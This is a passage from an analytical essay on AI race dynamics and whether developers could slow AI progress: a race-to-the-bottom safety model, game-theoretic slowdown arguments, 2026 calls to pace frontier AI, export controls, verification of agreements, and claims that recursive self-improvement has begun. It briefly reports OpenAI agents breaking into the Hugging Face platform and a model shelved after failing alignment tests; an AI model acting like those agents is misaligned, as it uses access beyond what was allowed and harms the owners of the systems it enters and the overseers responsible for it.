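4. Holding back is at least as good as overtaking when s(1 − e) ≥ s − d. This simplifies to se ≤ d, or s ≤ d/e.

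The leader can keep a safety level of at most d/e, the level in the paper, without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If d is at least as large as e, the leader can take every precaution.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Both teams want to avoid a disaster, and the better team wins, but only after dropping most of its precautions. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. The second team could then win by lowering its own safety to just below 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because it already expects a payoff of 0.3 from letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.6). The enmity in this calculation is the second team's, so even a leader who would not mind losing has to reduce its precautions if the second team would mind very much.

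Leads vary, so Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between zero and some upper limit. They compared three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. With an upper limit of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everybody's |
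|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. Only weak teams then reduce their precautions, and a weak team rarely wins when there are many teams.

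The researchers were surprised to find that complete ignorance is always the safest of the three situations. A team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether skipping safety precautions would decide whether it wins, but a team that sees a rival just behind it can. When enmity is very low and the upper limit is low, it can be safer for teams to know everybody's capability than only their own.

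The model assumes that somebody will build the AI, so none of this shows that somebody will. Teams choose how carefully to race but cannot stay out. Adding that option brings the model closer to the momentum view. Take two teams with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, and suppose each values a world without the AI at 0.3. If both race, the leader can expect 0.2 and the second team 0, so both would prefer that neither raced. But a team racing alone could take every precaution and be sure of 1. The leader does better by racing whatever the other team does, and the second team never does worse by racing. They both race, and although each team makes its own decision without being confused or under orders, both end up worse off than if neither had raced.

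### What the model leaves out

The teams in the model cannot make binding agreements. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, an agreement to take full precautions would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 1 and the second team's from 0.3 to 0.6, so both should be willing to sign. With an enmity of 1, the second team would get nothing either way, so the leader would have to offer it something, perhaps a share of the profits. Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce enmity, including shared discoveries and joint projects, and mention agreements as a way to escape the race to the bottom.

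An agreement also has to survive cheating. In the same example, the second team could secretly lower its safety from 1 to just under 0.8, win the race, and expect almost 0.8 instead of 0.6. Inspectors would therefore need to be able to detect a cut of 0.2. If the leader were further ahead, the second team would have to make a larger cut, which would be easier to detect. The paper's warning about information concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities, so it does not apply to inspections of safety precautions. In practice, though, it might be difficult to show inspectors the precautions without revealing the capabilities.

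The model also has only one race, with one prize. Real companies release one AI system after another and can respond to what their rivals did last time. If one company cuts corners, the others may do the same in the next round, and that prospect can keep them all more careful. But if the winner of some round gained a lead that nobody could ever close, the losers would have no way to retaliate. A company that saw such a round coming would have the most reason to cut corners in that round, when doing so would cause the most harm.

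The model already partly accounts for fear of disaster through e. Suppose a team rates its own success at 1, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −9. On the model's scale, where disaster is 0 and the team's own success is 1, the rival's success is worth 0.9, so e is only 0.1. If both teams felt this way, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 could take every precaution. But the model doesn't account for fear that spreads or changes. A bad accident might lower e for everyone in a week, and a year without accidents might raise it again.

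Fear would matter even more if precautions could not make the AI safe. A lone racer is sure of a payoff of 1 only because complete safety is possible in the model. If the best available precautions left an 80 per cent chance of disaster, the expected payoff from racing alone would be 0.2, and a team that valued a world without the AI at 0.3 would stay out if it trusted the other to do the same. Both teams would have to believe the 80 per cent figure, though, because a team that put the risk at 10 per cent would still race.

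### No step that starts it

Vinge also described a route to the Singularity that people might follow without knowing it. He called it intelligence amplification, meaning networks and tools that make their users more intelligent. In 1993 he thought that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks in any written intelligence test. He wrote that such work was proceeding "very naturally" and that most of the people doing it did not recognise it as intelligence amplification. He thought that the Internet was developing fastest of all and might lead to the Singularity first.

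Laboratories could automate AI research through small approvals like those in Anthropic's history. A laboratory might hand a hundred kinds of task to AI one at a time, each as soon as it saves money. After some years, the laboratory's progress could be too fast for anyone there to follow, but nobody could point to the change that started it. If the manager who handed over the sixtieth task had refused, the other changes would still have gone ahead, and someone would probably have handed over that task the following year.

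The manager's choice fails two of the three conditions for a human decision. The manager could have refrained, but did not know what the change would lead to, and refusing would hardly have changed the outcome. The process doesn't depend on competition either, since a laboratory with no rivals would automate the same tasks to save money. An agreement between competitors would end a race, but it would not stop this process unless it also limited automation within each company.

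*Momentum* describes how the French car industry grew in much this way. It began more than a century ago by making small numbers of luxury and racing cars. According to the essay, about 20 per cent of the French economy was later tied to cars. The economy came to depend on oil without anyone having to choose that.

The gradual route poorly describes a company such as OpenAI, which has set a date for its automated researcher. People can also choose where to stop a process that has no definite starting point, just as countries set a voting age even though nobody becomes an adult on one particular day. A company or a government could decide that people must keep doing certain research tasks, although the line would be somewhat arbitrary and somebody could always show that moving it by one task would do no harm. If Hughes was right about inertia, the line would also become harder to draw as AI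 took over more tasks, because fewer people at the company would still know how to do the work.

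## Whether developers and governments could choose to slow down

Chalmers's 2010 argument for a Singularity allows that people could prevent one even if every step is correct, because the argument applies only "absent defeaters." Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, meaning that whoever could build the next machine doesn't want to, or somebody else stops them. Chalmers thought a motivational defeater was the most likely to occur, though far from certain.

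Chalmers suggested that as a Singularity came closer, most people might no longer want to build machines that surpass them. Governments might also ban the work and enforce the ban by legal, financial or military means, although it was not obvious that this could succeed indefinitely. Machines might also decline to build successors, either because people had designed them that way or because they saw no benefit for themselves. But people might have to refuse early, because Chalmers accepted that a Singularity might be inevitable if the first machine to surpass them greatly valued building better ones and no comparable machine existed to restrain it.

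In his paper, Chalmers counts as defeaters only things that stop designers from using an ability they already have. Diminishing returns are therefore not a defeater, because they would mean that the ability was missing. This separates the question of whether machines could improve themselves explosively from the question of whether anyone would let them. The definition also avoids a problem that the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci raised on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) after hearing an early version of the argument. He took the clause about defeaters to mean that each premise holds unless something gets in the way. On that reading, the argument's conclusion would be true whether or not a Singularity happened.

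When Chalmers spoke to cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, most of them thought that their government would not try to prevent the creation of machines that could start a Singularity, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build them first.

### Technologies people have given up

Katja Grace thinks people accept this kind of answer too quickly. Her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down or avoided for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human genetic engineering. AI Impacts, the research group that published the essay, has since looked for more cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others.

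Biologists set the best-known precedent for slowing down. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. The pause held without a treaty or police to enforce it, but it was short, few laboratories could do the experiments, and a researcher who waited a year risked little more than being second to publish. The work then went ahead, and by 1982 the US government had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

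No one is known to have cloned a person since scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Grace points out that countries have held back from cloning and genetically altering people without any explicit agreement, even though these technologies could make them more competitive. A court in China imprisoned a Chinese scientist who had edited the genes of babies. But any competitive advantage from cloning would take about twenty years to appear, because a cloned child has to grow up first, whereas a company that stopped using AI to speed up its research could fall behind within months.

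Some of the forgone benefits were as large as those people expect from AI. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of that amount. No country has done it, and opponents have blocked even small experiments. But nobody could have charged the world for the cooling. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who would have profited the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies do expect to profit, and Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has claimed a potential market of $30 trillion.

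Nuclear power did offer profits to particular companies, and many countries restricted it anyway. Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Companies that built fewer plants also learned less about building them cheaply, so the restrictions had a growing effect. Three differences make AI harder to restrict in this way:

- A company can improve its AI by using it in its own research, even if it may not sell it.
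- A half-built reactor is easy to recognise, but a data centre that is training a new AI may look much like one that is updating a search engine.
- Two reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so even a partial ban helps. If a single AI system could endanger everybody, a ban that held in nine countries out of ten might achieve little.

Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". The cases support this conclusion, but none of them involved a technology expected to give its owner such a large advantage so soon.

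### When racing stops being worthwhile

Grace also has an argument that doesn't depend on precedents. The West Point answer assumes that the winner of a race would be glad to have won. Grace tests this assumption with a simple game in which two countries each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A country loses 1 point by building. If only one country builds, it takes 10 points from the other, and if both build, neither takes anything. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does.

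Now suppose that any building brings a risk of disaster, in which both countries lose 10 and nobody wins anything. Grace considers a risk of 50 per cent. A country that builds alone gains 9 without a disaster and loses 11 with one, which averages −1, so it would do better to hold back and keep what it has. If the other country is building, however, holding back means losing 10 for certain, while joining in means losing 6 on average. Each country therefore wants to do whatever the other does.

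The same calculation works for any risk of disaster, p. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is above zero only if p is below 45 per cent. Joining a rival who is already building is worth −1 − 10p, which is more than −10 if p is below 90 per cent.

| Risk of disaster | Best choice if the other country holds back | Best choice if the other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
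| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace made these numbers up and warns that human extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times the cost of the research. A larger loss strengthens the argument. If each country lost 1,000 in a disaster, the first threshold would fall from 45 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. The second would stay at 90 per cent, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. Each country would then hold back over nearly the whole range of probabilities if it could trust the other to do so.

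As in the earlier model of the race, this works only if the countries believe in the danger. People who expect to avoid a disaster will see a race they can win, even if others think it would destroy everyone who takes part. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that AI can be built safely, and has added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

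### What the companies asked for in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities grow. The next day, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Amodei had signed it, along with Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026).

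The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration, in a text that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Together, the signatories and their employers could have stopped much of the world's most advanced AI research that afternoon. The statement expressed a wish and had no effect on the pace of work. The wish was not new, as 93 per cent had agreed in an earlier survey of 51 experts, cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

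In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown straight away. Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. By 2026 that had changed, and Amodei thought that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. The plan had three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its promises.
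2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, because the other two need partners. The potential partners sounded willing to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk were among those who backed the call.

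*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Sacks also dismissed the alarm as a political ploy by the major companies, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). His question about permission is a good one, because each company could have slowed down that week, and a company that calls for restraint while going at full speed invites suspicion. But no company could slow down its rivals, and the companies may need permission to slow down together.

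On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had urged the companies to work together on slowing down, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (New York State Assembly, 2026).

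Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The suit shows that companies that slow down together face a legal risk that a company slowing down alone would not.

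Politicians did little in the meantime. In September, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. By late October, Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation on 30 November, less than three weeks after Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles, which cover risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement and the pacing of the most advanced systems. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one, and the government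 could block training it considered too risky. Leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for strict limits on 30 November, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

The compulsory wait would act directly on the research loop by limiting how often a new generation of AI could appear. A 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. Progress could still be very fast if each generation were a bigger step than the last. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a much stronger model.

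According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has already chosen to apply a 14-day version of this delay to itself, although that would still allow 26 generations a year.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. Among other things, he objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, above which safety rules would apply. That is about a hundredth of what Sacks said the leading models use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported the concern that such a low threshold would impose costs on smaller developers that richer ones could easily afford.

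Any fixed threshold for the size of training runs, even a much higher one, would become outdated. If algorithms keep improving as fast as they have since 2019, in about five years developers will be able to match today's leading models with a hundredth of the computing power. Legislators who want to spare small companies would therefore have to accept that some of these companies would eventually build very capable systems under lighter rules.

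Karpf shares some of this suspicion, despite agreeing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and that a commercial race is dangerous. Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it down, and the leader gains the most if everybody keeps their place. Karpf concludes that somebody else should set the pace. This is an objection to letting companies write the rules, and it does not weaken the case for having them.

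### What people actually stopped

In June, a US Commerce Department order using export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew them on 12 June and restored them on 1 July. Nolan reported that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the president's June executive order on AI disclaimed any licensing requirement.

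The government had the power to stop a company and used it without waiting for Congress. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that officials relied on powers not designed for advanced AI and gave the company no due process. The order covered only finished models, so it did not necessarily interrupt the research loop.

Companies have stopped their own work too. Altman said OpenAI paused training that summer because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved.

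In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI held back a finished product while its rivals were selling theirs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition leaves no developer able to do so. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a new model.

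A government request in December had less visible effect. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. The *New York Times* first reported the request, and Digg summarised its report in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

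The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, announced restricted access to the findings and new safeguards to keep the companies' models from helping anyone develop attacks. These measures went some way towards what the agency reportedly wanted, but the companies did not publicly agree to pause. They had received a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order in June.

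The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research at all, arguing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This argument applies the momentum view to a single field, and it is most persuasive when the discovery is an idea that others could find with modest resources.

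### Slowing down in one country

China is the main obstacle to a slowdown limited to the United States. Axios reported in July that American companies and officials fear such a slowdown would let China take the lead. How much it could achieve depends on how far ahead the United States is. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly released models, the best of which are Chinese, trail the best closed models by four months. The gap may be larger, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

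If American developers have a four-month lead and Chinese developers keep up their present pace, the Americans can delay their progress by four months before the Chinese catch up, whether they stop completely for four months or work at half speed for eight. Amodei hopes for a year or two. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, and that the United States therefore probably needs an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate.

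The United States can also try to lengthen its lead by slowing China down. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence for such chips if the data centre provides significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

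If all Chinese developers slowed to half speed, a complete American stop could last eight months instead of four. American developers could instead work at half speed and stay ahead for as long as the restrictions worked. The rule may therefore give one country real power to delay another. But it does not ensure that anyone will spend the extra time on safety, and a government that restricts its rival to win has little reason to slow down at home. The rule also gives China a strong incentive to make its own chips.

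Grace argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down. In August the Trump administration was planning to host a September summit on AI risk with President Xi Jinping, according to Fortune (2026). At the beginning of December, Lifland was still urging the United States to negotiate a slowdown.

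### What an agreement would have to achieve

In 2026 people managed to hold back particular models for a few weeks. Preventing an intelligence explosion would require holding back every developer close to the frontier at the same time, under an agreement that made slowing down safer for each of them than racing.

What an agreement to slow down requires depends on how dangerous the countries think AI is. In the middle row of Grace's game, each country wants to hold back if the other does. Neither would gain by cheating, so inspectors only have to reassure each country that the other is holding back. But if both countries put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent, a country that builds alone can expect to gain 7, and that reassurance makes cheating more tempting. Suppose inspectors can stop a country that cheats before any harm is done, and the country loses only the 1 it spent on building. They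 would have to catch more than seven in eight attempts to make cheating a loss on average. If a country that was caught lost 7 in all, catching more than half would be enough. Penalties can therefore make up for imperfect inspection if the other countries are willing to impose them.

Countries can secretly break agreements that lack inspection. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no system for checking compliance, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme. For AI, Chan and colleagues recommend preparing ways to verify future agreements, overseeing the data centres used for automated AI research more closely, and being able to pause particular work there. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help to distinguish a training run from ordinary computing, which is difficult from outside the building. They would be much less useful against a project that a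 government was hiding, which inspectors would need to detect by keeping track of the chips.

An agreement also has to deal with countries that stay out. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join. Governments could restrict chips in a similar way, by allowing sales only to buyers who accept inspection. The United States uses its control over chips mainly to hold China back, which offers China nothing in return for cooperating.

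Governments would also need limits on their own power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. Companies have some reason to worry about this after the June order, which officials imposed under laws written for other purposes. A company that expects unfair treatment is more likely to hide its work from inspectors.

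Inspectors also have to catch cheating before the cheater gains much from it, which becomes harder as research speeds up. At today's pace, a developer that broke an agreement the day after an inspection could make three months of progress before the next quarterly visit. If AI had made research ten times as fast, the same developer could make what would now be two and a half years of progress. An agreement would therefore be much easier to enforce if negotiators concluded it before the acceleration than if they waited for proof that it had started.

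## The case that it has already begun

Some of the people who would have to agree to a slowdown believe that the Singularity has already started. They seldom say whether they mean that AI contributes to making better AI, that it measurably speeds up AI progress, or that the acceleration would now continue without more people or chips. Hardly anyone clearly makes the last claim.

### What Altman, Musk and others have said

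Sam Altman has given three different answers in eighteen months. In June 2025 he wrote in his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. AI researchers use "takeoff" for the moment when AI begins to improve itself.

Altman went on to describe something less dramatic. He said that researchers were using AI to help them develop more capable AI, and that some scientists reported being two or three times as productive with it. Kahn (2025) reported in *Past the event horizon?* that Altman called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI system that rewrites its own code with no human help. Altman also hinted that AI was speeding up progress, but he based this on scientists' estimates of their own productivity,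 and a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). This claim is difficult to test because Altman expects the change to begin while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that each new ability could therefore pass for another sign that the singularity has arrived.

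On another podcast, released on 6 December, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Taken literally, his statements placed the Singularity in the past in 2025, in the present in July and in the future in December. A more charitable reading is that in 2025 he used the word for AI that helps researchers, and by December for something closer to AI that replaces them. On that reading, Altman has never claimed that the acceleration sustains itself.

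Altman's metaphor also changed from an event horizon, a point of no return, to a button that people can decide not to push. In December he spoke of pushing "the button" on full recursive self-improvement, doubted that this would go well for people, and called for limits on how fast and how far it could go.

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complains that many of Altman's statements sound like "pitches", and a company seeking investment benefits if people believe a new era has begun. That suspicion fits the first two statements better than the third, in which Altman asked for limits on work OpenAI is doing.

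Elon Musk has been more consistent but less specific. Axios reported that he declared in January 2026 that we had entered the Singularity, and repeated it in late July, adding that AI was "already superhuman at many things". The Israeli news site Walla reported in *הסופר-אינטליגנציה כבר כאן* that Musk announced the arrival of superintelligence in November, after an AI-assisted proof of a famous mathematical conjecture. On 22 November he wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software, according to a Ticker News item that srmanuel (2026) reposted in *Welcome to the Singularity*. Better driving software does not help anyone build better AI. Musk seems to use the word for impressive AI in general, so these statements support, at most, the claim that AI contributes to its own improvement, which hardly anyone disputes.

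Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, may have gone further. *What is the singularity?* (Mark, 2026) reproduces a post on X that quotes him as saying in November that recursive self-improvement was making AI more intelligent at a shocking rate, and that "it's occurring now, this month." If the quotation is accurate, Schmidt was claiming that AI measurably speeds up AI progress. But a few sentences in someone else's post don't reliably show what he thinks, let alone that the claim is true.

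Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered the Singularity on 1 January and that Stripe had been operating on that basis ever since. Kahn (2026) reports their figures in *Welcome to the singularity*. New sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50 per cent in a year, the biggest jump in its history, and the typical new customer was earning 50 per cent more than the previous year's new customers had at the same stage. One-person firms account for much of the growth in new companies, probably because AI agents now do work that once required employees.

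These figures show AI changing the economy, not AI improving AI. The two are connected because new businesses pay for AI, and that money buys more chips. But an acceleration that depends on more chips is not self-sustaining.

### Clark's forecast and Clark's announcement

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, has set out the evidence in more detail than the others. In *Import AI 455* in May 2026, Clark estimated about a 60 per cent chance that a leading AI model would be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and a 30 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Clark did not expect it in 2026. The forecast relied mainly on public tests of the skills that AI research requires.

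| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a paper's results from its code and data | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| Compete in 75 machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Speed up the training code of a small language model | 2.9 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |

A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make that training code four times as fast. AI did less well at a task closer to a whole research project, which was to train small language models further so that they did better on standard tests. The models trained by the best AI systems scored 25 to 28 per cent, while versions trained by specialists at AI companies scored 51 per cent.

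Clark argued that AI might not need brilliant ideas to automate its own development, because ideas that change the field are rare and most progress comes from laborious engineering. People take a system that works, make it larger, find out what breaks, and fix it. AI was already good at much of this work.

Clark's main doubt was still about AI's creativity. In one project, mathematicians had a Gemini model try about 700 open problems. It produced 13 solutions, one of which they found mildly interesting. Clark wrote that if AI had not automated its own research by the end of 2028, current methods would probably have a basic flaw that only people could fix.

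Five months later, on 17 October, Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok that "the singularity is here." The lecture, which Clark (2026) published in *Import AI 477*, cited AI solutions to old mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. Clark added that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

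Clark used "singularity" to mean a period in which AI speeds up science and technology, including its own development, until people struggle to keep up. The May forecast was about AI that builds its successor alone, so the announcement did not mean that the forecast had come true early. The code figure is weaker support for Clark's claim than it looks, because ten times as much code need not produce ten times as much progress. AI can write long programs where a person would have written short ones, and it can run many experiments that nobody would have thought worth the trouble.

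Anthropic's corporate position is more cautious than Clark's lecture. According to Axios, the company says that Claude is already helping to make stronger AI and may soon do almost all of the research and engineering. METR has since found some measurable acceleration at the company.

### The mathematics of 2026

Supporters' most striking evidence is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. In August Claude had improved an old partial result on the same problem,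 which Anthropic had made clear was not a proof. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, considers the three months between the partial result and the full proof the most important part of the story.

In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, such as finding the best way to divide a network, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as finding exact solutions to some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Inventing one takes the kind of creativity that Clark had found missing in May.

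These successes were part of a wider pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples to conjectures made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Searching for counterexamples can take more patience than insight, but most of the AI results were of other kinds.

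Mathematics may be the first field to have gone through something like a Singularity in Vinge's sense. Few people predicted the results even a year ahead. In October OpenAI published 722 papers at once, on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. People still had some control, though. VentureBeat notes that they chose the problems, supplied the first strategies and had to interpret the results. Their share of the work may be shrinking, since Google says its Cogentic system produced six papers with no human involvement after the initial prompt.

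### Whether hard problems show a feedback loop

An AI system's success in mathematics does not by itself show that AI is improving AI. If people had built Claude without any help from AI, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as impressive, but there would be no feedback loop. An AI system that could not prove theorems would still be part of the loop if it wrote good training code.

The speed of the results is not conclusive either. Suppose that an AI system's mathematical skill starts at 50 and rises by 10 points a year, and that the famous open problems all require a skill between 91 and 100. The system solves none of them for four years and then all of them in the fifth. The number of solutions jumps suddenly, although the AI improved at the same pace throughout.

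Bauschard argues that some of the new knowledge is used to build better AI. The best candidate for an example is another of OpenAI's October proofs, about multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which is the basic operation in modern AI. With the method taught in schools, doubling the length and width of the grids multiplies the work by 8. The best known methods had reduced this to about 5.2 for very large grids, and the new proof reduces it to at most about 4.8. But earlier records did not make computers faster in practice, because the methods require so much extra work that they save time only for grids far larger than anybody uses. Unless the new method is different, this proof by AI has not made AI any cheaper to train. The more modest improvements to training code in Clark's table are better evidence of a feedback loop.

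A more promising argument is that an AI system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis should also be able to do AI research. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, drew this conclusion two days after the proof appeared, writing that models were "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). Wang thought the remaining obstacles were specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation.

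Those obstacles could be large. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof step by step, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas and quickly find out which ones work. But a new idea about training AI may need a large and expensive experiment, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a big one. Some parts of AI research, such as making code run faster, resemble mathematics in this respect, and AI has improved very quickly at them, but choosing which expensive experiment to run resembles it much less.

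The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI's success in mathematics to extend to AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

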